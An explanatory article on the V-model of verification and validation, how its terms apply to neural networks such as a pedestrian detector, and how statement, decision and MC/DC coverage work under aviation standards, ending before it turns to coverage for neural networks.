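# The V-model of verification and validation, and whether code coverage makes sense for neural networks

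## The V-model and the parts of a neural network

The V-model is a diagram of how engineers specify a system and then test it. The left arm runs down from users' needs to the code meant to meet them. The right arm runs back up through the tests, with each level of testing opposite the level of specification it checks. Teams that build safety-critical software, such as software for brakes or flight controls, usually use some version of this diagram. Many also measure code coverage, the share of a program's structure that their tests have exercised, to judge how thorough the testing was. Both practices were developed for software that people write line by line, but cars and aircraft are starting to carry neural networks, which get their behaviour from examples. Is code coverage still a useful measure of how thoroughly such a component has been tested? If not, what other evidence could replace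 it?

### Down one arm and up the other

A project starts at the top left of the V with user needs, stated in the users' own terms. Engineers derive system requirements from these needs. A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do, precise enough to test. "The car shall react quickly to obstacles" is not precise enough, because no measurement could show whether a car complies. One level down, designers define the architecture by splitting the system into parts and deciding how the parts exchange data. Detailed design then describes each part closely enough for a programmer to start work, and the code is at the bottom of the V.

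The tests climb back up in the opposite order, so the right-hand side of this table happens from the bottom row to the top.

| Specification (left arm) | Testing (right arm) | What a failure usually means |
|---|---|---|
| User needs | Acceptance testing | The system does not serve the people who have to use it |
| System requirements | System testing | The assembled system breaks a written requirement |
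| Architecture | Integration testing | Parts that work alone do not work together |
| Detailed design | Unit testing | One part departs from its own design |

Most of these comparisons are verification, which checks whether the product meets its stated requirements, but the top row is validation, which checks whether it serves the real need.

The pairing affects work on the left arm long before anyone runs a test. In its 1995 systems engineering handbook, NASA tells engineers to choose the verification method for each level while they are still writing that level's requirements. They are then less likely to write a requirement nobody can measure, and they find out early what verification will cost. That cost can determine which of two competing concepts a team chooses, and if the team wants to test on an engineering model, somebody has to specify and pay for the model from the start.

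Shishko and Chamberlain write in *Management Issues in Systems Engineering* that, on the way up the V, systems engineers are responsible for ensuring that only verified items go into the next larger assembly, where verification starts again. If an assembly of verified parts then malfunctions, engineers can check the connections between the parts first.

### Where the V came from, and whether it sets an order of work

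Kneuper (2018), in *Die geschichtliche Entwicklung des V-Modells*, a short history of the model, finds the pairing already in the first published life-cycle model for software, which Herbert Benington presented at a conference in 1956. Kneuper credits the V shape to the American software engineer Barry Boehm, who drew it in a 1979 paper to give verification and validation more prominence. Boehm assigned the upper part of the V to validation and the lower part to verification, according to *The V-Model*, an appendix to the textbook *Model-Based System Architecture*. The appendix dates the idea to the 1960s, probably from several independent sources, but has no public document to cite for it. PPI's *Description of The Wedge Model™*, an article from a systems-engineering training firm, names NASA as a possible origin. Boehm's drawing is the earliest known, but someone may well have sketched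 a V before 1979.

In 1991 Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz presented a "Vee" for engineering whole systems, including hardware. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2024) still uses their definition, in which the Vee starts with user needs at the upper left and ends with a user-validated system at the upper right. NASA was teaching their chart to its project managers by 1995.

The diagram is what matters for testing neural networks, but in Germany the name *V-Modell* mostly refers to a government standard, which describes activities, documents and roles in far more detail. The defence ministry began the project in 1986, according to Prechelt's university lecture slides, *V-Modell XT*. A prototype followed in 1989, and Kneuper reports that the standard became binding for the armed forces in 1991 and for the federal administration a year later. The 1997 version allowed for iterative development.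 Its 2005 replacement, the V-Modell XT (for "extreme tailoring"), lets each project assemble its own process from modules. Prechelt finds only a remnant of the V in the arrangement of its decision points, and Kneuper remarks that the letter now stands more for *Vorgehen*, German for "procedure", than for a shape.

Engineers disagree about whether that diagram also prescribes the order of work. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, an online reference article for systems engineers by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, treats the V as the main example of a sequential process planned in advance, but adds continuous checks with users. The article's opening list classifies the V differently, as "evolutionary sequential". NASA was stricter in 1995. Time runs from left to right on its chart, and a project cannot go back once it has passed a control gate, a formal decision point. If user requirements change significantly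 after the preliminary design review, the project should stop and start a new V. NASA still allowed detailed work at the very beginning, including trial hardware or software to find out what users want, and a series of overlapping Vs for successive releases.

According to PPI, the V diagram shows the products of engineering work and how each solution relates to the problem it answers. PPI rejects the idea that the V is a process, and says the diagram "is silent on how the work products were created". A team may have created those products in strict sequence or by constant revision. The time dependencies that do exist are mostly about when work can finish. A team can't finish a propulsion system before its engine is finished, but it can start work on both on the same day.

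PPI's reading fits current practice better. In S&P Global's *The V-Model, recompiled*, the car-parts supplier Aptiv describes automated pipelines that run coverage checks and tests linked to requirements before any change enters the shared code. In effect, each change repeats part of the V. The blog SE-Trends lists "from left to right" as a misconception about the model, because some teams write the desired behaviour as tests before the rest of the work begins.

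The choice of reading matters a good deal for neural networks because developers build them in loops, collecting data, training, measuring and going back for more data. A strictly sequential V would rule out this way of working regardless of how the networks are tested. If the V only records relations, it allows the loops, and the harder question is whether every item on the left has a counterpart on the right that can really check it.

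### One requirement and its tests

Suppose requirement R12 for a car's emergency-braking function is that it shall apply the brakes exactly when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead and the car is moving faster than 10 km/h. A real requirement would be longer and would probably account for speed better. The programmer implements R12 as one decision: if distance < 20 and speed > 10, brake. A tester then writes a test suite, a collection of tests that each have an input and an expected output.

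| Test | Distance | Speed | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 15 m | 30 km/h | Brake |
| T2 | 15 m | 5 km/h | Do not brake |
| T3 | 40 m | 30 km/h | Do not brake |
| T4 | 20 m | 30 km/h | Do not brake |

T4 is the only one of the four that would catch the error if a programmer typed "20 or less" instead of "less than 20".

The expected outputs in the last column come from a test oracle, which is any source of the correct output for a given input. Here the oracle is R12 itself, so anyone who can compare two numbers can fill in the column without running the program. This independence is essential, because if the tester had copied the expected outputs from the program's own answers, the suite would pass even if those answers were wrong.

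Traceability means recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement and check it. For R12, the record would name the braking module, the line containing the decision, and T1 to T4. In Shishko and Chamberlain, systems engineers keep these links in a matrix, while SE-Trends describes them as a triangle between requirements, tests and implementation. In its 1996 guidance on health-care software, NIST, the American standards institute, said verification and validation help establish traceability to system requirements, as well as correct and complete implementation.

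The links are useful when something changes. If the safety team raises the distance in R12 from 20 to 25 metres, the record points to the line of code that has to change and to T4, whose expected output becomes "brake". The other three tests stay the same.

### What a neural network consists of

R12 assumes that the distance to an obstacle is known. The system must first detect the obstacle, such as a pedestrian in a camera image. Nobody has managed to write usable rules for recognizing a pedestrian from pixel brightness, so developers use a neural network for this task.

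To a computer, a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers. A neuron is a small calculation on such a list. It multiplies each input by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one further number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

In many networks the neuron then applies the ReLU function (short for "rectified linear unit"), which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged:

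a = max(0, z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation, the number it outputs for a given input. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights 0.8 and −0.3, and bias 0.1. For the inputs 0.5 and 2.0, the sum is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the activation is 0. If the second input is 1.0 instead, the sum and the activation are both 0.2. The same neuron can therefore have an activation of zero for one picture and well above zero for another.

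Neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron in the first layer takes the picture as input, and each neuron in a later layer takes the activations of the layer before it. The last layer, called the output layer, has two neurons in this example, one producing a score for "pedestrian" and the other a score for "no pedestrian". The output layer usually doesn't apply ReLU, and a fixed formula turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Without ReLU, or another function whose graph isn't a straight line, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

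With one middle layer of 100 neurons, the pedestrian network has 1,000,302 parameters: 10,000 weights and a bias for each of those neurons, plus 202 parameters in the output layer. Networks in real use have many more layers, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

No programmer chooses these values. Training starts from random weights and a large collection of examples, each a picture with a label that says whether it contains a pedestrian. The training program runs a batch of pictures through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label: about 0.51 when that probability was 60%, and about 0.11 when it was 90%. The program then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly,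 and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developers pick. After many thousands of these steps, the outputs mostly match the labels, and the developers freeze the weights.

A network with a million adjustable numbers can nearly memorise its training pictures, so a good match on them proves little by itself. Developers therefore hold some pictures back as a test set, which plays no part in setting the weights. Of 50,000 labelled pictures, they might train on 40,000 and keep 10,000 for testing. If the network gets 9,700 of those right, its test accuracy is 97%. In V-model terms, the test set is a test suite whose oracle is the label on each picture. Many developers also hold back another portion for choosing between versions of a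 network. They call it the "validation set", but the name is unrelated to validation in the V-model.

Once its weights are fixed, a neural network is ordinary arithmetic, and the same input normally gives the same output, so randomness usually isn't what makes it hard to test. But parallel processors may add the numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding in the last digits and can occasionally change a very close decision. A chatbot may also answer the same question in two ways, because the software around the network picks each next word partly at random, using probabilities that the network computes repeatably. A pedestrian detector doesn't have this random step. If it misses the person in a particular picture today, it will almost certainly miss the same person in the same picture tomorrow, so a tester can reproduce the failure as often as the investigation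 needs.

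## Building the product correctly and building the correct product

The tests for R12 can show that a braking function follows its requirement, but not that the requirement was a good one. Software engineers usually explain this difference with two questions from Barry Boehm. In verification, the engineer asks "Am I building the product right?", and in validation, "Am I building the right product?" UC Irvine's course handout *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) gives both questions alongside formal definitions that Boehm published in 1984.

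The formal definition of verification matches the question of whether engineers are building the product correctly. They determine whether the products of one development phase "fulfill the requirements established during the previous phase". For example, the design has to fulfil the requirements, and the code has to fulfil the design. The formal definition of validation is narrower than the question of whether they are building the correct product, because it only requires them to evaluate the software at the end of development "to ensure compliance with software requirements". If the requirements omit something that users need, software that follows them passes both checks even though it is the wrong product.

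Boehm's 1984 article is titled *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, so he almost certainly didn't want engineers to accept requirements without checking them. But an engineer who worked only from the formal wording would have no reason to question them.

### What the standards mean by validation

IEEE, a professional engineering body that publishes standards, started with the same narrow sense. In its 1986 definition, which O'Reilly's *Validating the System* quotes, validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements". By 2004 the definition had two halves, and DOE's *Validation*, a US Department of Energy glossary entry, gives both. The first keeps the 1986 wording. Under the second, engineers must provide evidence that the software "solves the right problem", for instance by using the proper assumptions about the system, and that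 it satisfies its intended use and its users' needs. "Or" joins the halves, so a team that only checks specified requirements can still call its work validation. The current edition, IEEE (2024), requires both conformity to requirements and a product that satisfies its intended use and user needs.

The international standards define verification and validation in nearly identical sentences. According to SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, verification confirms through objective evidence that a system fulfils "specified" requirements. According to SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". SEBoK adds "system" in brackets to the first definition and "stakeholder" to the second, because a reader could otherwise easily take the two sets of requirements for the same one. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI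 in road vehicles, has the same pair of sentences without the bracketed words, as *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) quotes it.

The online edition of NASA's systems engineering handbook relates verification to the "shall" statements in the approved requirements, and validation to the concept of operations, a document that describes how people will use the system. Engineers may use the same methods for both, such as tests, inspections and demonstrations, but a validation test needs realistic conditions and typical users. Engineers can apply this distinction more easily than the ISO wording because it identifies which document to work from and who has to take part.

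How far back validation reaches also depends on who is responsible for what. *Reference Information for the Software Verification and Validation Process* (Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill, 1996), guidance on health-care software published by NIST, excludes the correctness of the system requirements from software verification and validation. The software team only has to show that its own requirements trace back to them. This division of labour leaves a serious gap unless somebody else examines the system requirements. By contrast, one definition of *validation* in NIST's current glossary is about whether a product meets a stakeholder's "true needs and expectations", and it does not mention written requirements.

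The broad sense of "validation" is more useful because engineers already have "verification" for comparing a product with its written requirements, and they need another word for checking whether those requirements were the correct ones.

### Validation on the left arm

Most of the tests on the right arm of the V are verification, and engineers can validate requirements on the left arm long before there is any code to run. It is therefore wrong to describe the left arm as verification and the right arm as validation, as people often do.

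DO-254, a standard for airborne electronic hardware, applies validation only to the requirements. According to a Siemens white paper, it defines validation as determining that the requirements are "the correct requirements and that they are complete". Verification then evaluates the implementation against them. In principle, a team could finish validation in this sense before anyone builds a circuit board.

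NASA also makes its project managers responsible for validating software requirements. The guidance accompanying *SWE-055*, which explains this rule, lists methods that don't need finished software. A team can draw a prototype on paper, hold a review with people whose viewpoints conflict, or go through the planned test cases with the customer. Going through test cases works because writing them requires thinking through how the application will operate. NASA's handbook adds that validation is especially valuable in the earliest phases, when the project can still change direction cheaply. NIST's *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983) already started with the requirements phase and continued into maintenance.

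A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, includes both verification and validation for the requirements, the design and the finished system. Verifying requirements means asking whether the team defined them correctly, while validating them means asking, "Are we building the right thing?" *Requirements development, verification, and validation exhibited in famous failures* (Bahill and Henderson, 2005) also treats verifying and validating requirements as separate tasks from verifying and validating a system. Boehm's division of the V into an upper and a lower part is much closer to both of these accounts than the division into left and right is.

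Even with good definitions, engineers can disagree about whether a real failure was one of verification or validation. In its guidance on requirements validation, NASA cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter. A piece of ground software supplied data for trajectory models in English units, while the interface documentation specified metric units. By NASA's account, the English units followed the requirements, and validation could have caught the mismatch between the requirements and the interface documentation. But the interface documentation also stated what the software had to produce, so an engineer who treats it as the requirement would call the same mistake a verification failure.

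### A braking system and a wheelchair user

Suppose the emergency-braking function uses a pedestrian detector to find people in the road. Requirement R13 states that the detector shall report a pedestrian exactly when a person on foot is in the lane ahead. Whoever wrote R13 forgot wheelchair users. A corrected version would include them, and a real requirement would also have to cover children on scooters and people lying in the road.

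The detector may or may not meet its requirement, and the requirement may or may not include wheelchair users, so there are four cases.

| | Detector follows its requirement | Detector departs from its requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement includes wheelchair users** | The car brakes for people on foot and in wheelchairs. Verification and validation both pass. | The detector misses wheelchair users at dusk. Verification fails, if there is a test at dusk. |
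| **Requirement forgot wheelchair users** | The car brakes only for people on foot. Verification passes and validation fails. | The detector always misses wheelchair users, and misses people on foot at dusk. Both fail. |

The case at the bottom left is the hardest to discover. Every test derived from R13 passes and is properly linked to its requirement, and code coverage could be 100%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the oracle has the same gap as the product. A tester who thought of a wheelchair user would look up R13 and write "no pedestrian" as the expected output.

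The bottom right could also include a detector that reports wheelchair users even though R13 restricts it to people on foot. That behavior is useful, but it fails verification, and a conscientious engineer might remove it as a defect. A failed test only shows that the product does not match the requirement, so it is worth finding out which is wrong before changing either.

Validation won't automatically reveal that R13 omits wheelchair users. The team won't notice the omission if it tests the car on a closed track with walking dummies. Bringing in typical users isn't enough either, because a car's users are its drivers, and the person in the wheelchair is someone the driver encounters. NASA's handbook also mentions "other stakeholders", and the team needs them here. A wheelchair user who read R13 in an early review would probably spot the problem within minutes. The team could then correct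 R13 and add new tests, and any later failure to detect a wheelchair user would be an ordinary verification failure.

### Whether a dataset can be the specification

Correcting R13 settles which people the detector has to report, but nobody can write down what those people look like to a camera. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "specifiability" to mean the ability to describe a system's intended function, including its safety and the conditions in which it operates. Engineers rely on this description to know what to build and to show that they have built it. Machine learning makes the description difficult to write because, as the white paper notes, people often use machine learning for problems that are hard to specify in the first place.

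Many requirements can still be written down. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) gives an example specification for a network that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles. The specification requires 40% of the data to come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each at night.

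If pedestrians are equally common in all four conditions, these figures average 88% of pedestrians overall (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 85%). Requiring only the 88% would be a mistake, because a network that recognised 98% of pedestrians by day and 73% at night would have the same average but miss more than a quarter of the people in the dark.

But the figures make sense only if somebody can already tell which pictures contain a pedestrian. People label the pictures and the dataset records their judgements, so some engineers treat the dataset itself as the specification. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) calls it, "to some extent", an enumerated version of the specification, meaning one that lists cases instead of stating a rule. The 2021 white paper suggests that data could count as detailed requirements. Kuwajima and colleagues propose using the test data as the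 requirements specification and the training data as a large part of the design specification.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies the idea to a network that classifies runway signs. The datasets represent the high-level software requirements, and engineers check them as they would any requirements, for accuracy, consistency and compliance with upstream requirements. A tool stores links between the data and those upstream requirements. The engineers then review sample pictures for compliance, and a chart shows the number of pictures for each data requirement.

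There is a good case for treating labelled data as a specification. A labelled picture works like a row in the test table for R12. A customer and a supplier can look at it together and agree on the answer. They can also control changes to it. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recommends tracking new data and corrected labels as engineering change orders, the formal records that manufacturers use when they alter a part. And if a specification is whatever the builder works from, there is a strong argument that the training data are one, because the network's behaviour comes largely from them.

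However, R12 gives an answer for every possible distance and speed, while a dataset gives answers only for the pictures in it. With 256 levels of brightness per pixel, the number of possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures are meaningless noise, but those that a car's camera might record are still far too numerous to list.

A bigger problem is that the same examples can fit several rules. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy* describe an experiment in which a small network learned to distinguish drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters changed the positions, they found that it had learned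 where the shapes were, not what they looked like. Classifying by position and classifying by shape both fit every label in the training data. A short written requirement, such as "classify by shape, wherever the shape is", would have ruled out the position rule.

Engineers also need something to check the dataset against. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* itself requires them to validate every input-output pair against the specification before training. If the dataset were the whole specification, this check would compare it with itself. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) raises the question of how anyone can trust the specification of the data, and points out that conventional verification has a similar problem. An engineer who proves that a program has some property in a given environment must assume that the descriptions of both the property and the environment are correct.

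*Trustworthy AI* suggests two solutions. Engineers can check the description of the data by a different method, such as statistics, or they can start with a description small enough to inspect by hand and then refine it. Both are practical. According to *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), a draft aviation standard includes a similar step, which requires developers to validate that the data requirements are correct and complete. But both solutions require a description of the data that is separate from the data itself.

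The wheelchair example shows why this separate description is necessary. Any reviewer who reads R13 can question the words "on foot". If the author of R13 also organised the data collection, the 50,000 pictures might include no wheelchair users, and a reviewer looking through them would have to notice the absence. Or the 10,000 test pictures might include five wheelchair users, and a network that missed all five could still classify 99.95% of the test pictures correctly.

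So a dataset can be part of a specification, at a level below the written requirements that describe who and what should be in it. It is valuable because it records human judgements that nobody can express as a rule, but it can't show whether the people who collected the data thought of everyone. Kuwajima and colleagues reach a similar position. They criticise the usual practice of collecting data first and then splitting off a portion for testing, because nobody knows how that portion relates to the conditions of real use. They propose that developers specify the test data at the start, get the customer's agreement, and only then collect the pictures.

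### What held-out accuracy shows

The pedestrian network's held-out accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures, is 97%. This result counts as verification only if the developers had already written a requirement to compare it with. Suppose R14 requires the network to classify at least 95% of daytime pictures from the car's own camera correctly, and the test pictures are a random sample of such pictures. The 97% then has a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point in either direction, at the 95% confidence level, so it is good evidence that the network meets R14.

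Christian Kästner argues in his textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) that accuracy measures a model's fit for a problem, not its correctness. An accuracy of 99% may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis but terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions. On this view, measuring accuracy is closer to validation than to verification, because someone has to judge whether the result is good enough for the purpose.

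Engineers who build computer simulations use the word "validation" in a related way. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' training material *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) defines it as comparing a model with real-world observations that reflect the model's intended use. For example, a traffic model meant for busy periods should be compared with rush-hour data, not data from a quiet Sunday morning. By this definition, held-out accuracy could count as validation if the test pictures came from the roads where the car will drive.

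As Kästner explains, the standard procedure draws training and test data from the same distribution and assumes that this distribution represents the one in real use. That assumption is often wrong. A model that does well on scans from one hospital may do much worse at another with different equipment and patients. Even a perfectly chosen set of pictures couldn't show whether an emergency braking system stops the car in time, or whether its false alarms annoy drivers so much that they switch it off.

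Held-out accuracy is evidence for verification only if a requirement specified both the accuracy and the kind of pictures in advance. It can contribute to validation only if the pictures represent real use, and the team still has to try out the whole car.

Fixing a figure in advance doesn't guarantee that it is sensible. The Carnegie Mellon slides give an example of cancer screening in which 5 out of 10,000 people have cancer. A program that always answers "no cancer" is correct for 9,995 people but finds none of the five who have cancer. It would still pass verification against a requirement of at least 99% accuracy.

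### Why a "validation set" does not validate

Developers compare versions of a network on a validation set and keep the one that scores highest. The versions usually differ in their hyperparameters, which are settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate or the number of layers.

The winning score tends to be too high. Suppose a developer trains 20 networks, each of which would get 97% right in the long run, and compares them on 1,000 pictures. By luck, some will score a little above 97% and some a little below. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 98% on average, although it is no better than the others. In practice the networks will make many of the same mistakes, which usually reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

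For this reason Kästner counts validation data as part of training, even though these data influence it only indirectly, and recommends a separate test set that developers ideally use only once. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* goes further by reserving the final test set for a quality or certification team. Developers never see this "certification set", so they can't tune the network to it, even by accident.

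Choosing between versions is a design decision, and nobody checks during this procedure whether the network serves a real need. If the collected data contains no wheelchair users, the validation set won't contain any either, and the developer will choose the network that is best at finding other people.

The term "data validation" can also be misleading. In the 2021 white paper, it means verifying that the data have the desired qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. If a team has written those qualities down as requirements, this check would count as validation under IEEE's older definition, but in Boehm's question-and-answer sense it is verification of the dataset.

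### Specifying a general-purpose language model

People can agree on the correct label for most pictures shown to a pedestrian detector, but a language model that summarises an email discussion has no single correct output, because many different summaries would be good. Kästner writes that developers can compare such outputs with a reference answer, ask people to judge them, or check individual properties such as length and factual correctness. Kuwajima and colleagues described conditions of use in terms of weather and time of day, but these conditions are harder to describe for a language model. The largest models have trained on so much text that Kästner thinks it is increasingly difficult to imagine what would fall outside their training distribution.

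Some developers publish a document that describes how their model should behave. Parts of it could serve as requirements in the V-model's sense, if they are precise enough to test. "The model shall reply in the user's language" is precise enough, at least for users who write in one language at a time, but "The model shall be helpful" would first need criteria that two judges would apply in the same way. Even a very precise document would only support checks of particular properties, because it couldn't list the correct reply to every prompt. A model that followed all of it would have passed only verification. The developer would still have to find out from users and other people affected by the replies whether the document describes the model they need.

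## What code coverage measures and what it justifies

The tester who wrote T1 to T4 worked from requirement R12, not from the code, and so can't tell whether some part of the program never ran. A coverage tool records which parts run during the tests. The percentage it reports depends heavily on what it counts as a part. Safety-critical projects mostly use statement coverage, decision coverage, and modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

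### Three criteria applied to one rule

Suppose a car has two sensors that measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, and their readings in metres are x1 and x2. If the readings are far apart, at least one sensor is wrong. Requirement R15 therefore states that the car shall raise an alarm exactly when the two readings differ by more than 2 metres. The programmer writes one rule:

alarm if x1 − x2 > 2 or x2 − x1 > 2

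The program starts with the alarm off, and a single statement switches it on when the rule is true. Engineers call the whole rule a decision. Each of the two comparisons is a condition, meaning a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not". Let P stand for x1 − x2 > 2, and Q for x2 − x1 > 2.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. Here, one test with the readings (4, 0) reaches 100%, because P is true and the program switches the alarm on, so every statement runs. But a program that raised the alarm for every pair of readings would also pass this test. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites a textbook verdict that statement coverage is "so weak that it is generally considered useless".

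Decision coverage requires each decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Adding (0, 0), where the alarm should stay off, achieves this and exposes the alarm that always sounds. But Q is false in both tests. If the programmer had typed x2 − x2 > 2 by mistake, Q could never be true, yet both tests would pass with 100% decision coverage. On the road, the alarm would stay silent whenever the second sensor's reading was too high.

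MC/DC deals with this problem by requiring tests that show each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) describes it as a criterion for complex logical expressions in safety-critical software. The usual evidence for a condition is a pair of tests that differ only in that condition and produce different outcomes. Three tests provide this evidence for the alarm rule.

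| Readings (x1, x2) | P | Q | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | False | False | Off |
| (4, 0) | True | False | On |
| (0, 4) | False | True | On |

P and the alarm change between (0, 0) and (4, 0), while Q stays false. Q and the alarm change between (0, 0) and (0, 4), while P stays false.

At least three tests are necessary. When Q is true, an "or" rule raises the alarm whatever P is, so P can change the outcome only when Q is false. The pair of tests for P must therefore have one with both conditions false and one with only P true. Likewise, the pair for Q must have one with both conditions false and one with only Q true. The two pairs can share the test with both conditions false. The exact readings don't matter, so (100, 50) would work as well as (4, 0).

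Multiple condition coverage is stricter still, because it requires tests for every combination of condition values. No set of tests could achieve it for the alarm rule, since P and Q can't both be true. For longer decisions, the main obstacle is the number of tests, because n conditions can have 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC usually needs only n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues give an exercise with 36 inputs. Trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, whereas 37 tests could be enough for MC/DC.

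Decisions of that length are rare. The tutorial reproduces a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five airborne systems from 1995. Two of the expressions had 36 or more conditions, and about 81% had only one. For a decision with one condition, MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage.

### What the aviation standard requires

How much of this a team has to do depends on the harm a failure could cause. Developers of airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard to get regulators' approval, and a safety assessment gives each piece of software a level based on that harm.

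| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |

Hayhurst and colleagues describe these requirements for DO-178B, and DO-178C kept them when it replaced DO-178B in 2011. Developers of level D software, the lowest level at which a failure still affects safety, don't have to measure structural coverage, but they need tests for every high-level requirement. So tests based on requirements are the foundation, and the standard adds coverage as a check on those tests when a failure would be more serious.

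NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page in the agency's software handbook, requires MC/DC for safety-critical code in NASA projects. A project that can't achieve it has to request a waiver.

### Tracing a gap to its cause

Testers must first write tests from the requirements, including the expected outputs, and reviewers must check that every requirement has tests. The team then runs the tests with a coverage tool to find code that the tests didn't exercise.

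Suppose the suite for R15 contains only (0, 0) and (4, 0). The tool reports that Q was never true, and the team has to find out why. The simplest explanation is a missing test. R15 applies no matter which reading is higher, so the tester adds (0, 4) and takes the expected output, "alarm", from R15. If the programmer typed x2 − x2, the new test fails and the team finds the mistake.

The gap could also mean that a requirement is missing. Perhaps R15 covered only the case where x1 is higher, and the programmer realised that the opposite case was just as dangerous and added Q without telling anyone. The code is then better than the requirement, so the team should write the missing requirement, have it reviewed and test against it.

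Or perhaps Q is left over from an earlier model of the car, and the team should delete it. DO-178B also recognises "deactivated" code, which a team keeps on purpose for a different configuration of the product. The team then has to explain why the code is there and why the tests don't run it.

A tester could read the code, pick readings that make Q true, and record whatever the program does as the expected output. Coverage would rise to 100%, but the new test would have no independent oracle. Guidance on DO-178B, which Hayhurst and colleagues quote, rejects tests written from the code for this reason. It adds that such tests can't find a requirement that nobody implemented, because they start from existing code. Hayhurst and colleagues also object to the phrase "MC/DC testing", because coverage is a measure of tests and not a way of writing them.

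### The three jobs of coverage

In this procedure, coverage helps a team find requirements it hasn't fully tested, find functions nobody intended, and decide when to stop testing.

Tests for every requirement may still be incomplete because programmers can implement the same requirement in different ways. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of setting x to twice y, which a programmer could write as 2 × y, y + y or y ÷ 0.5. A tester who works from the requirement doesn't know which version the programmer chose. For R15, one programmer might take the absolute difference between the readings, and another might use the condition "P or Q". The tests (0, 0) and (4, 0) exercise all of the first version but never make Q true in the second. The coverage report shows this gap, so the tester goes back to R15 and tests the case where x2 is higher.

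Unintended functions are harder to find from the requirements, because no requirement mentions them. Suppose a programmer added "or x1 = 999" to the alarm rule while debugging and forgot to remove it. The alarm would then sound at (999, 999), although the readings agree. A tester working from R15 has no reason to try 999. The three tests in the table would still achieve 100% statement and decision coverage, but an MC/DC report would list "x1 = 999" as a condition that was never true. This is a good argument for requiring MC/DC where a failure could be catastrophic.

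A team also needs a rule for when to stop testing, because it can't test everything. If each reading is a 32-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. Full coverage gives the team a definite stopping point, and an auditor can check whether the team has reached it, but it doesn't prove that the untested pairs would all give correct results.

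Developers disagree about whether MC/DC is worth its cost. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which 74% of respondents called the cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. But they also cite a 2000 study of satellite software by Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson, in which the additional tests for MC/DC found important errors and did not cost much more than achieving lower levels of coverage. A study of one satellite can't settle the question, but unlike the survey, it measured what the additional tests found.

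### What makes a criterion usable

*Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) gives a formal definition of a coverage criterion. For each goal i, let C(i) be the set of all tests that would meet it. A suite S meets the goal if it contains at least one test from C(i), and its coverage is:

coverage = number of goals that S meets ÷ total number of goals

MC/DC requires three tests of the alarm rule: one with both conditions false, one with only P true, and one with only Q true. The suite (0, 0) and (4, 0) includes two of them, so its coverage is 67%. Adding (9, 0) leaves coverage at 67%, while adding (0, 4) raises it to 100%. A tool that counts conditions instead would report 50% for the original suite, because those two tests show the effect of P but not of Q.

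The formula only works if the list of goals is finite. *Rule-based Test Generation with Mind Maps* (2012) describes a finite test goal as "basically a check list", and gives MC/DC as one example. A program has a finite number of statements, decisions and conditions, so a team can tick them off. If the goal were to try every possible sequence of readings, however long, testing would never finish and the formula would have no total to divide by.

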